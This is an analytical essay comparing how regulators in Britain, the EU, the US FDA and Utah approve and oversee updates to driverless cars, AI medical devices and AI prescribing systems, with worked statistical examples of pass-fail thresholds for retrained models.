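Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes roads in Great Britain safer overall. To be authorised, a vehicle must pass the Act's self-driving test, which requires it to be capable of driving itself safely and legally, without a person controlling or monitoring it, in the places and circumstances for which it is designed.

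Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the vehicle drives itself. This requirement came out of a joint review by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which proposed that a company vouch for the safety of every system put forward. The Scottish Law Commission also reported strong support for a national safety assurance scheme and noted that the scheme would have to deal with software updates. A later paper in the review separately covered approving updates and a power to make companies issue them.

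Under the Act, the company must ensure that its vehicles continue to pass the self-driving test. Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, for instance when vehicles no longer pass. The power to vary matters most for updates, because ministers can remove a type of road or weather from the authorisation and leave the cars in service in other conditions. Inspectors will also investigate incidents without assigning blame and recommend improvements.

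The British scheme resembles a driving licence more closely than type approval does. The law sets a standard of driving, makes someone responsible for maintaining it, and lets the state restrict the permission if the driving deteriorates. But the state tests a licensed driver's own ability, whereas the British company is responsible for its software's ability, which can change suddenly.

The government is implementing the Act in stages. In June 2025 it scheduled the first pilots of taxi and bus-like services without a safety driver for spring 2026, and full implementation for the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the main authorisation scheme is not yet in force.

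In comments on the planned safety principles, techUK, a trade association for technology companies, doubted that comparing driverless cars directly with human drivers can be fully meaningful, because data on human driving are incomplete and rarely match the conditions in which a particular system operates. It added that no single metric will suit every vehicle everywhere. Its members have an interest in flexible standards, but the point about data is sound. For example, judging whether a driverless taxi is safer than careful drivers on wet nights in Leeds requires knowing how often careful drivers crash in those conditions.

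### The EU's fixed tests for parking

Since 2022, the EU has regulated fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which has much in common with the UN's approach. The regulation covers the maker's safety management system, the traffic scenarios that its safety concept must address, the validity of its simulations, and the data it must report from cars in use. The maker needs a certificate for the management system before a vehicle can be approved, according to *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* from the KBA, Germany's approval authority.

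Until 2026 a maker could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU under this scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its owner at no more than 30 km/h. In exchange, the Commission added detailed tests. In one, testers block the car's path with an object the size of the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect. They place it behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in the middle of a parking space. The car has to stop, then continue once they remove it. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for more scenarios.

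The collision rule is also simpler than the careful driver standard. A parking car must avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path, even if a human could not have done so. This is reasonable at parking speeds.

Fixed tests like these are easy to repeat on a new version, and an outsider can understand the result. They work for car parks because traffic is slow and the range of situations is small. On city streets, a list of that length would leave out most of what matters, and a maker could train its system to pass the tests without making it much safer. The UN's choice of safety cases is easier to defend for those streets, though it makes updates harder to deal with.

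### Keeping a safety case up to date

One objection to safety cases is that each covers only a particular version of a system. Its test results apply to the weights that were tested, and retraining replaces them. If a system has separate parts for seeing, predicting and steering, its engineers can sometimes show that changing one part doesn't affect the evidence about another. But many newer systems are end-to-end, which means that a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Retraining such a model leaves no part unchanged, so all the earlier results about the car's behaviour are about the previous version. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN drafting group to consider how the rules should treat end-to-end systems. It noted that people have little insight into how these models reach decisions, that their behaviour can be difficult to reproduce, and that investigators may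 struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

Supporters can reply that the maker can keep the safety case up to date. Much of it does not depend on the weights: the list of hazards, the recordings of local traffic, the brake tests and the company audit. The maker can rerun its stored scenarios on each new version and update the results. The structure of the argument stays the same, and an assessor need only examine what has changed.

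Rerunning the same scenarios on each new version works well for evidence from simulation, as long as the simulator is accurate in the conditions where the new version behaves differently. It works less well for evidence from the road. If the old version drove ten million kilometres without a serious crash, the new version still starts with no kilometres of its own, and the maker has to explain why the old record should carry over. A maker that keeps retraining its system until it passes the same 5,000 scenarios also learns less from each pass, so it needs new scenarios that the developers have not seen.

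An approval authority examines the original safety case with some care, but if the maker revises it every month and decides alone whether the conclusion still holds, the later versions get no outside review. The authority could check a sample of them, or keep some test scenarios secret and run those itself.

### The test update with nobody at the wheel

Suppose the maker of a driverless taxi makes the test update. An error here is a simulated scenario that the car handles badly, and a careful human driver would handle 9% of the same scenarios badly in any weather. The old version, at 8%, was better than the human in all conditions. The new version is better overall, at 7%, but worse on rainy nights, at 11%.

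The retrained car still meets the standard if it is judged on its average performance, which is the best of the three drivers, but not if it has to match the careful driver in each set of conditions, because it falls short in one of them. The British aim of safer roads overall favours judging by the average. A safety case under Regulation 185 could lead to either result, depending on its claims. If one of them is about rain at night, the retraining has made it false. The new results strengthen a safety case whose only claim is that the car is safer than a careful driver across the whole operating domain.

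Simulation gives the maker a much better chance of noticing the rise in errors than road tests do. If the maker runs 1,000 rainy-night scenarios on both the old and new versions, errors rise from 80 to 110, a difference that chance would seldom produce. But the authority may not learn of the rise, and under the Dutch proposal it would not have to re-approve the new version. Catching the problem would then depend on whether the maker's procedures required separate results for each kind of weather.

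A maker that does notice can release the new version but exclude rainy nights from its operating domain, an option few other products allow. Passengers would then get the lower error rate of 6.6% the rest of the time. The taxis would have to stay parked on rainy nights, and a car caught in a sudden shower would need a safe way to end its trip. In Britain, once the Act is fully in operation, ministers could impose the same limit by varying the authorisation.

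## Medical devices: changes agreed in advance

American medical device law sets a general threshold for when a change needs another review, which the UN's driverless car rules seem to lack. Since 2022, it has also let a manufacturer agree with the FDA on a plan for particular updates before building them. The manufacturer can then release those updates without another review, as long as they pass the tests in the plan.

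### When a change needs a new submission

Most AI devices reach American hospitals by the 510(k) route, in which the FDA clears a product after its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, called the predicate. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, 1,553 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026 had been cleared this way. Another 40 took the De Novo route, for lower-risk devices with no predicate. The remaining 21 went through premarket approval, the most demanding review.

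The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the approval. Improvements count too, so retraining that makes a tool much better at finding tumours is a significant change.

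The maker applies this test itself. If it concludes that a change falls below the threshold, it documents the change internally and keeps selling the device. A clearance therefore works much like type approval for cars. It covers a design, and the company judges which later versions must go to the authority.

*Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* argued that the old rules cause minor problems for AI models that makers retrain occasionally, and major problems for models that learn in or near real time.

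### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA introduced the change plan, which it calls a predetermined change control plan, in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave it an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer can make a change without the new 510(k) or supplement it would otherwise need if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA may require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff stressed that the section applies to all devices, not just those with AI, and that plans are optional.

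Most of the detail is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in December 2024 after a 2023 draft. The agency reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025 and kept the three-part plan. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can take another approach that satisfies the law.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards. It also states how often updates will come, whether people or software will apply them, and whether every copy of the device will get the same updates. The FDA recommends that the description include a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.

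The agency names three kinds of change that may suit an AI device. The first is improving performance by retraining on new data of the same type, from the patients the device already serves. The second is changing the inputs, such as accepting scans from a different make of scanner or adding the patient's age. The third is adding a claim about a group within the approved population, once the maker has enough data on that group.

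No plan may take a device outside its intended use. Most changes to the indications for use (the conditions and patients the device is for) are also unsuitable, because the FDA finds it hard to judge their safety in advance. In one FDA example, a company has a tool that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and trains it to spot collapsed lungs as well. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the company needs a new submission because it was not in the plan.

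The FDA will consider plans for continuous learning, in which software applies updates automatically, and suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go. It will also consider plans that let copies of the software adapt to individual hospitals, provided the maker explains which local conditions justify a change.

For each change, the modification protocol explains how the maker will handle data, retrain the model, test it against set pass marks, and release the update. Developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model. The test data should represent the intended patients by age, sex, race and severity of disease, and should generally come from hospitals that did not supply the training data. The maker compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one, because small declines from one version to the next can add up to a large one.

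The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and describes how the tests control those risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them.

The FDA must reach the same finding about the device with each planned change as it does about the unchanged device. If the FDA and the maker cannot resolve problems with the plan, the maker can withdraw it and still get the device authorised.

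### Failed tests and information for users

In the protocol, the maker should commit to a rule for failures. If a new version misses a pass mark and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records it and does not release the change. The maker may repeat the test only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

The maker must also follow the protocol's methods. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, and the plan covers this change. But the company has to use a different method from the protocol's to establish the right answers for its test cases, so it needs a new submission. This is strict but reasonable, because the FDA never sees the new version and its confidence in it depends entirely on the tests it reviewed.

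If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

The labelling should state that the device uses machine learning and has a change plan, and that updates may alter its performance, its inputs or how users should operate it. The FDA recommends that, after an update, the maker add a summary of current performance, a description of the change and the data behind it, and an explanation of how the maker will tell users about updates. The agency also suggests that makers consider whether users will be able to read the new labelling before installing an update, and whether they will be able to refuse the update.

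### One of the FDA's examples, with numbers

The guidance describes intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker intends to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan allows a retrained version if it gives significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes it catches, stays within a set margin of the original's.

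The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the original model catches 900 of 1,000 test episodes and the margin is three percentage points. The maker collects data as the protocol prescribes, retrains the model and runs both versions on the same episodes. False alarms fall significantly. The new version catches 20 episodes that the original missed but misses 25 that the original caught, for a total of 895.

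The estimated loss of sensitivity is half a point, but the true loss could be larger, because 1,000 episodes are only a sample. The maker therefore has to show that a loss of three points is unlikely. If *b* is the number of episodes lost, *c* the number gained and *n* the total, the upper limit on the loss, with 95% confidence, is about

(*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*.

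For this update the limit is 1.6 points, so it passes. An update that lost 40 episodes and gained 20 would fail, even though its estimated loss is within the margin:

| | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes lost | 25 | 40 |
| Episodes gained | 20 | 20 |
| Episodes caught | 895 | 880 |
| Estimated loss | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Upper limit on the loss | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |
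| Result with a three-point margin | Pass | Fail |

After the first update passes, the maker revises the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without a submission to the FDA. If it later applies for another change, it must summarise the updates made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review them again.

In another version of the FDA's example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. The plan has no tests for prediction, so the maker needs a new submission. A better model can still change how a ward works, as with the early alarm that nurses might come to distrust.

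The law also requires a competitor that uses an updated device as a predicate, or benchmark, to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not the one now on sale, unless the FDA has cleared the updated version in a later submission. Doctors can therefore treat patients with an updated version before competitors can use it as a predicate.

### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. Version 2 adds a second AI model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the system reverts to version 1.

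Its developers, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it ruled out (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The plan required version 2 to be no more than ten points worse than version 1 on either measure, and to meet the same overall targets as the original. Version 2 met both requirements. Its improvement over version 1 amounts to six patients and could easily be due to chance.

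A ten-point margin is generous. By the formula above, a version that lost four detections among the 83 patients and gained none would have passed that part of the test. It would have failed the separate requirement that sensitivity be significantly above 30%, so here the fixed target was a better safeguard for patients than the comparison between versions.

The study has two weaknesses that matter for later updates. The company had already used the same 300 patients to test version 1 for its authorisation. If it uses them again for versions 3 and 4, each pass will be weaker evidence, as with a driverless car retested on the same scenarios. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this. The plan also called for comparisons within subgroups, but many subgroups were too small for firm conclusions, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues treat those results as exploratory. Among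 patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions detected the disease in only 11.8% of those who had it.

### Few devices have plans, and the public sees only part of them

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity. Because makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, the researchers concluded that some unidentified barrier other than inexperience was discouraging companies.

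Use of these plans may be growing. In the second quarter of 2026, 12 of 86 newly authorised AI devices (about 14%) had records that mentioned a plan, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), though this covers only one quarter. In radiology, the field with most of the AI devices, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 devices with plans by April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025. Most of the planned changes involved retraining, algorithm tuning or compatibility with more equipment.

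Outsiders can read only summaries of these plans. Of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined, 90% had a public list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% an explanation of how users would hear of changes, and 72% an impact assessment. Among the plans with such an explanation, 30% relied on writing to users directly and 70% on changes to the labelling or instructions, so a hospital that doesn't reread these could easily miss an update.

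The radiology review scored each public summary out of eight for completeness, and the scores ranged from zero to eight, with an average of five. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's public database and the device's own summary disagreed, and the reviewers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand. No summary described continuous monitoring of performance, or how far performance could drift before the maker had to retrain. The confidential plans may contain both, but hospitals cannot see those plans, so they cannot check whether a maker is keeping to its limits.

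### Device changes in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, how a change is handled depends on what the notified body certified. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body certifies the device's technical file. It must approve in advance any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use, and it decides whether to supplement the certificate or carry out a new assessment. For most other devices, including much diagnostic software, it certifies the maker's quality system and checks a sample of technical files. The maker must notify it of substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices that system covers. Ordinary retraining may not count as either kind of change, in which case the maker handles it under its own procedures.

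The EU guidance MDCG 2020-3, from a group of national authorities, covers significant changes to devices that still rely on certificates from before the current regulation. Makers may keep selling these devices for a transitional period only if they do not significantly change the design or intended purpose. The guidance treats a changed algorithm as significant, but not an ordinary bug fix. People often turn to it for an EU counterpart to the American threshold, but it does not cover other devices. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that changes to those are mainly handled through notified bodies and quality systems.

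The regulation therefore has no direct equivalent of the FDA's plan. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would let makers agree change plans with their notified bodies, but this has no effect until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. For now, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes, the EU's provision for systems that keep learning is in the AI Act, which also accepts changes declared in advance. Makers of medical AI have to satisfy both laws, which differ on what counts as an important change.

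### Can makers foresee the changes that matter?

A maker writes its plan before the first version goes on sale, when it knows least about how doctors will use the device. It can predict that it will retrain on more scans, but is much less likely to predict that hospitals will want a different output or that the model will be useful for another disease. Even if it predicts such a change, the FDA may reject it as too hard to assess in advance. Critics can reasonably say that plans cover the updates that needed the least supervision, while larger ones still need a new FDA review.

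Recent clearances give this objection some support. In the same quarter in which 12 AI devices had records mentioning plans, the FDA also cleared 12 through the Special 510(k), a shorter review for changes to a maker's own device. Innolitics reports that these changes affected outputs, patient populations and how staff acquire images, among other things. Companies evidently still go back to the FDA for such changes, and the shorter review may be less trouble than designing tests for a version that doesn't exist yet.

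But a device with a modest purpose can still undergo large engineering changes. Fibresolve's plan allowed it to gain a second model of a different design and three new inputs, because it still diagnosed the same disease and had to pass tests set in advance. Plans restrict what a device is for and how well it must perform, but can leave the maker considerable freedom over how it works. In that respect, the FDA comes close to certifying a competence.

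Under a plan, the company also has to choose the measure and the pass mark before there are any results, so it can't pick whichever measure makes the new version look best. An FDA reviewer can object to a weak test at that stage, which is much harder once patients are using the update.

In April 2026 the FDA rejected a more radical alternative, a request from the company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency also said a company with one clearance may not be proficient in the processes that produced the cleared device. The FDA suggested change plans as a way to achieve some of Harrison.ai's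 aims.

Plans agreed in advance work less well for systems that keep learning or that can do many things. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) presents them as the way to regulate medical agents that improve themselves after release. That seems optimistic as long as the FDA recommends limiting plans to a few specific changes. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning.

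Generative AI also makes the tests harder to design. An alarm is right or wrong, but someone has to judge whether a paragraph of advice is good, and makers increasingly use another AI model as the judge. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative devices raises the possibility of benchmarking a modified device again. It does not say what evidence a maker needs when an AI judge selected the change, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which proposes that the protocol should then include a separate clinical evaluation. Without one, a model could pass the test by learning what the AI judge rates highly, without helping patients.

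### The test update in a clinic

Suppose the test update is a retrained diagnostic tool that makes fewer errors overall, but its error rate among patients over eighty rises from 8% to 11%. Without a plan agreed in advance, the maker has to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rise surely could, but a maker that looks only at the average will see a small improvement and may conclude that it doesn't need to make a submission.

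Retraining on newer data of the same kind is the most ordinary change a plan can cover, and whether the update passes depends on the plan's pass marks. The update easily passes a test of overall accuracy. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers which high-risk groups they will evaluate, but it lets them choose the groups and margins in each plan.

Suppose the plan does set a margin for patients over eighty, and the test set includes 100 of them. The new version gets five patients wrong that the old version got right, and two right that the old version got wrong. The estimated rise in errors is three points, with an upper confidence limit of 7.3 points. With a ten-point margin like Fibresolve's, the update passes. With a five-point margin it fails, but with a sample this small, a version exactly as good as the old one would often fail too.

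Testing more patients makes the result more reliable, but doesn't necessarily make the test stricter. With 1,000 patients over eighty and the same pattern of errors, the upper limit falls to 4.4 points and the update passes the five-point margin as well. To stop the update reliably, the plan would need either a margin below three points and enough elderly patients to apply that margin, or a fixed ceiling, such as 10%, for each age group.

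If the update fails, releasing it only for younger patients would change the indications for use and probably require a new submission. Fibresolve's fallback suggests that the maker could instead keep the old version for patients over eighty and use the new one for everyone else, if its plan described this arrangement and the tests for it. The error rate would stay at 8% for the older patients and be 6.6% for everyone else. The overall rate would be 6.7%, lower than if the new version handled every case.

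## Approving the company: the FDA's Precertification pilot

Change plans cover only the updates that a maker foresaw for one device. From 2017 to 2022, the FDA explored a broader option, in which it would assess a software company and then review its products more lightly. Approving the company could cover updates that nobody had foreseen, but even a well-run company can release a bad update.

### How the scheme was meant to work

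The FDA launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in July 2017. The agency reasoned that software developers change their products every few weeks or months, while hardware makers do so every few months or years. The FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) sets out the details in a working model, a regulatory framework and a test plan.

Nine companies took part. Apple was one of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Senate Democrats question if FDA's digital health pre-certification will 'compromise public safety'*. The group was small partly because a US agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget to request the same information from ten or more people or companies, as the FDA explains in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

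Under the working model, the FDA would begin with an "excellence appraisal" of the company, looking for evidence of five qualities: product quality, patient safety, responsible clinical evaluation, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. Assessors would examine, for example, how the company manages risk, controls changes, tests its software and oversees suppliers. Companies could use their own performance measures, offer existing certificates such as ISO 9001 as evidence, and decide which part of the business the appraisal would cover.

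The FDA would then decide whether and how to review each product, based on its risk and the results of the appraisal. Low-risk software from a precertified company might go on sale without review. Riskier software would get a streamlined review, which left out whatever the FDA had already checked about the company.

In return, the company would monitor its products in use and share the results with the FDA, so that data collected after release could replace some of the evidence normally required before sale. The legal standard of safety and effectiveness would stay the same. A merger, a move into a new field of medicine or recurring problems among patients could lead to a new appraisal of the company.

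In a mid-year update, the FDA (2019) reported that its first appraisals took three or four days each. The appraisal teams included at least one expert each in software, clinical practice, premarket review, compliance and business operations. They asked company staff to demonstrate their work on selected products and explain how the company used its measurements to make decisions.

### Did a good appraisal predict a good product?

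The scheme depended on a link between the quality of a company and the quality of its products. In its test plan, the FDA said a high correlation between the two would support using company appraisals as part of the evidence for a product.

The FDA started with software it had already reviewed. Staff cut each application down to the parts a streamlined review would keep, then gave these to experienced reviewers with a mock appraisal summary. The reviewers generally said they could reach a decision. This is weak evidence for the scheme, because staff had based the mock summary on visits to the pilot companies and on public comments. The exercise tested whether reviewers would be satisfied with this information, but it did not test whether companies that do well in appraisals make better devices.

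A second test, on new products, was better designed. A company would submit a full application, but an independent team would first see only a shortened version and the appraisal results. If the team found gaps, it could ask for specific parts of the full application. The FDA would base its official decision on the full application, which would also show whether the shortened version had left out anything important.

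Few devices were available for this test because only nine companies took part and the FDA had limited formal use of the scheme to the De Novo route. The final report doesn't include how often the short and full reviews agreed, or a figure for the correlation that the FDA had hoped to find when it planned the test. Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, had already said in September 2019 that firm conclusions would need more appraisals. He was presenting *U.S. FDA Update* to other countries' device regulators (Shuren, 2019).

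Because the companies could use their own measures, the FDA found more than 250 that overlapped, often with different names or formulas for much the same thing. The agency had also begun the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

One useful finding about audits from the pilot was that the FDA learned more from data on how a company's processes performed over time than from the written procedures. The agency considered a company more mature if it could point to a specific occasion when its measurements had led it to improve a device, and less mature if it could show only that staff had followed the documented process.

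The FDA concluded that appraisals could not replace specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It also needed to do more work before it could identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It still thought appraisals could shorten reviews by letting its staff concentrate on what they could not learn from examining the company.

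### The senators' objections

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith questioned the scheme in October 2018, soon after the FDA cleared an electrocardiogram sensor for Apple's watch. They asked about its legal basis and how the agency would monitor products after release. The FDA replied in June 2019 that precertification was critical for smart oversight of a rapidly changing field, according to MedTech Dive. It also said its powers under the De Novo route were sufficient.

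The senators were not satisfied and sent 18 more questions that October. Mezher (2019) reports in *Senators Reiterate Concerns About FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* that they doubted Congress had meant the De Novo route to support a pilot that would "fundamentally alter" how the FDA reviews devices. They asked what limits the agency would put on companies' choice of measures. They also asked how it would know that companies' performance data were accurate, since it did not plan to collect the raw data.

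The pilot largely confirmed the legal objection. A De Novo decision creates a new class of device, with special controls that also apply to similar products from other companies, so the FDA could not limit controls designed for the pilot to participating companies. It also could not require those companies to provide more information than existing law did. The FDA had acknowledged in its 2019 working model that it might need new powers to implement the scheme fully. In September 2022 it concluded that the scheme was not practical under its current powers and that a new approach would need legislation. Three months later Congress authorised change plans instead.

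The problem of the 250 measures suggests that the senators were also right to worry about how much freedom companies had.

### The PIP breast implants

A French scandal shows what can go wrong when an auditor relies on a company's procedures. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000.

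According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in the case, *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In those years it never looked at PIP's business records or had any implants checked. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

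For implants in the highest risk class, which included breast implants from 2003, EU law required the notified body to examine the design file and certify the design as well as audit the company's procedures. The notified body also had to inspect the factory when it assessed the quality system, and periodically afterwards. It could make unannounced visits and test products during them. The approval covered both the design and the company, but the implants that PIP sold did not match the design.

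The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if there were signs that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations, which included deciding whether the certificate could stand. The court also held that notified bodies are involved to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law. National courts had already disagreed about this. A French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, while the German courts that had ruled on such claims had rejected them, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

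This rule is weak because the duty to investigate depends on warning signs, which an auditor who announces every visit and never tests a product is unlikely to find. The EU has since replaced the directive that the court was interpreting with the Medical Device Regulation, which requires notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years.

A hidden substitution is easier to detect in software than in implants. One implant can differ from the next, so an inspector has to take samples and send them to a laboratory. A checksum can confirm that a hospital is using the version of a program that the maker tested, and an inspector can run a new version on thousands of stored cases, often within hours.

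But these checks help only if someone carries them out, and TÜV Rheinland did not use its right to test products. They are also less reliable when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company could show inspectors a different version from the one customers use. Collecting new patients' scans and establishing the right diagnosis for each is also expensive, even though running the model is cheap.

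The PIP case is mainly evidence about deception. But a maker may follow its procedures and report its results honestly, and still end up with a retrained model that is worse for some patients. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether good procedures lead to good updates, which is what the FDA wanted to learn from its pilot.

### What a company certificate can support

Assessing companies saves time because much of what reviewers read in an application describes how a company writes and tests software, which is the same for all its products and need only be checked once. It also lets a trusted company fix a dangerous fault in days. An agency could not review every version of a product that changes every five hours, as Cursor's coding agent does, but it could examine the team and the tests behind those versions.

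One objection is that companies change too. Staff leave, owners cut budgets, and a new division may not work like the one that passed the audit. The FDA's list of reasons for a new appraisal covers some of these changes. The auditor's incentives are also a concern when the company chooses and pays the auditor, as European device makers do with their notified bodies. The FDA planned to do the pilot appraisals itself but considered accrediting outside firms to do later ones.

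A more basic problem is that a careful company can still produce an inaccurate trained model. In conventional software, programmers write the rules, so careful reviews and tests can bring the product close to its specification. A neural network learns to recognise a tumour from data, and its accuracy depends on that data, the difficulty of the task and some luck in training. Suppose two equally careful companies build the same diagnostic tool, one with 5,000 scans from three hospitals and the other with 500,000 scans from sixty. Both could deserve the same certificate, but the second company's tool will probably make far fewer mistakes.

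A company certificate can support the claim that the maker kept its test data separate from its training data, recorded its failures as well as its successes, and released the version it tested. This is valuable because regulators rely on makers' own tests under almost every form of approval, including change plans. But the certificate does not establish an error rate or show that any particular rate is low enough. Regulators therefore have good reason to combine company certificates with product approvals, as the UN's rules on software updates and driverless cars do.

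### The test update at a precertified company

Suppose a precertified company makes the test update to its diagnostic tool, and the tool then does worse for patients over eighty. The FDA's examples of reasons for a new appraisal do not include ordinary retraining, so the company keeps its status.

The usual threshold would still apply, but under the regulatory framework the FDA would not require a new submission if the special controls for that type of device effectively dealt with the risks of the change and the intended use stayed the same. Those controls could include parts of the company appraisal and monitoring after release. A company with good test procedures could argue that they covered routine retraining. If the FDA disagreed, the company could submit a shortened application.

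If the company released the update, the kinds of measure that the FDA collected in the pilot would probably not reveal the problem:

| Measure | How companies calculate it | Likely effect of the test update |
|---|---|---|
| Defect density | Confirmed defects per 1,000 lines of code | None, because the code is the same |
| Deployment failures | Failed releases in the past 30 days | None, because the update installs normally |
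| Complaint rate | Complaints divided by units sold | Little, unless doctors notice a pattern |
| Regression test failures | Failed retests divided by all retests, for parts the update should not affect | A rise only if the company retests each age group |

The scheme also included monitoring of each product's performance, which might show a lower overall error rate. Without the raw data, the FDA could not break that rate down by age and would have to rely on the company to do so.

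A good company's testing would find the rise in errors among patients over eighty. One company might still release the update to everyone because it reduces errors overall, while another might keep the old version for older patients. Both could have tested properly and kept honest records, so both would remain precertified, even though patients over eighty would face a higher error rate with one company's product than with the other's.

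## Licensing an AI to practise: prescribing in Utah

Utah lets a few AI systems do work that state law reserves for licensed clinicians. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, and Nolla Health's system writes new prescriptions for acne. Physicians check everything at first and less as each system builds a record, much as they would with a trainee. This comes closer to certifying a competence than car or device approval does, because the permission covers a task and grows with evidence that the system can do it. But Doctronic's contract with the state has no rule for what happens when the company changes the model.

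### What the state permits

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a licensing agency to relax a rule for one company for up to 12 months, and can extend the agreement twice. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers "one named company, one described product, and one defined set of tasks". It is not a licence to practise, and the office can end it at any time for any reason. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the office plans to show the results to legislators.

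The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed contract despite its title, sets out how Doctronic's system renews a prescription. The patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

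Under the contract, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The contract lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass marks.

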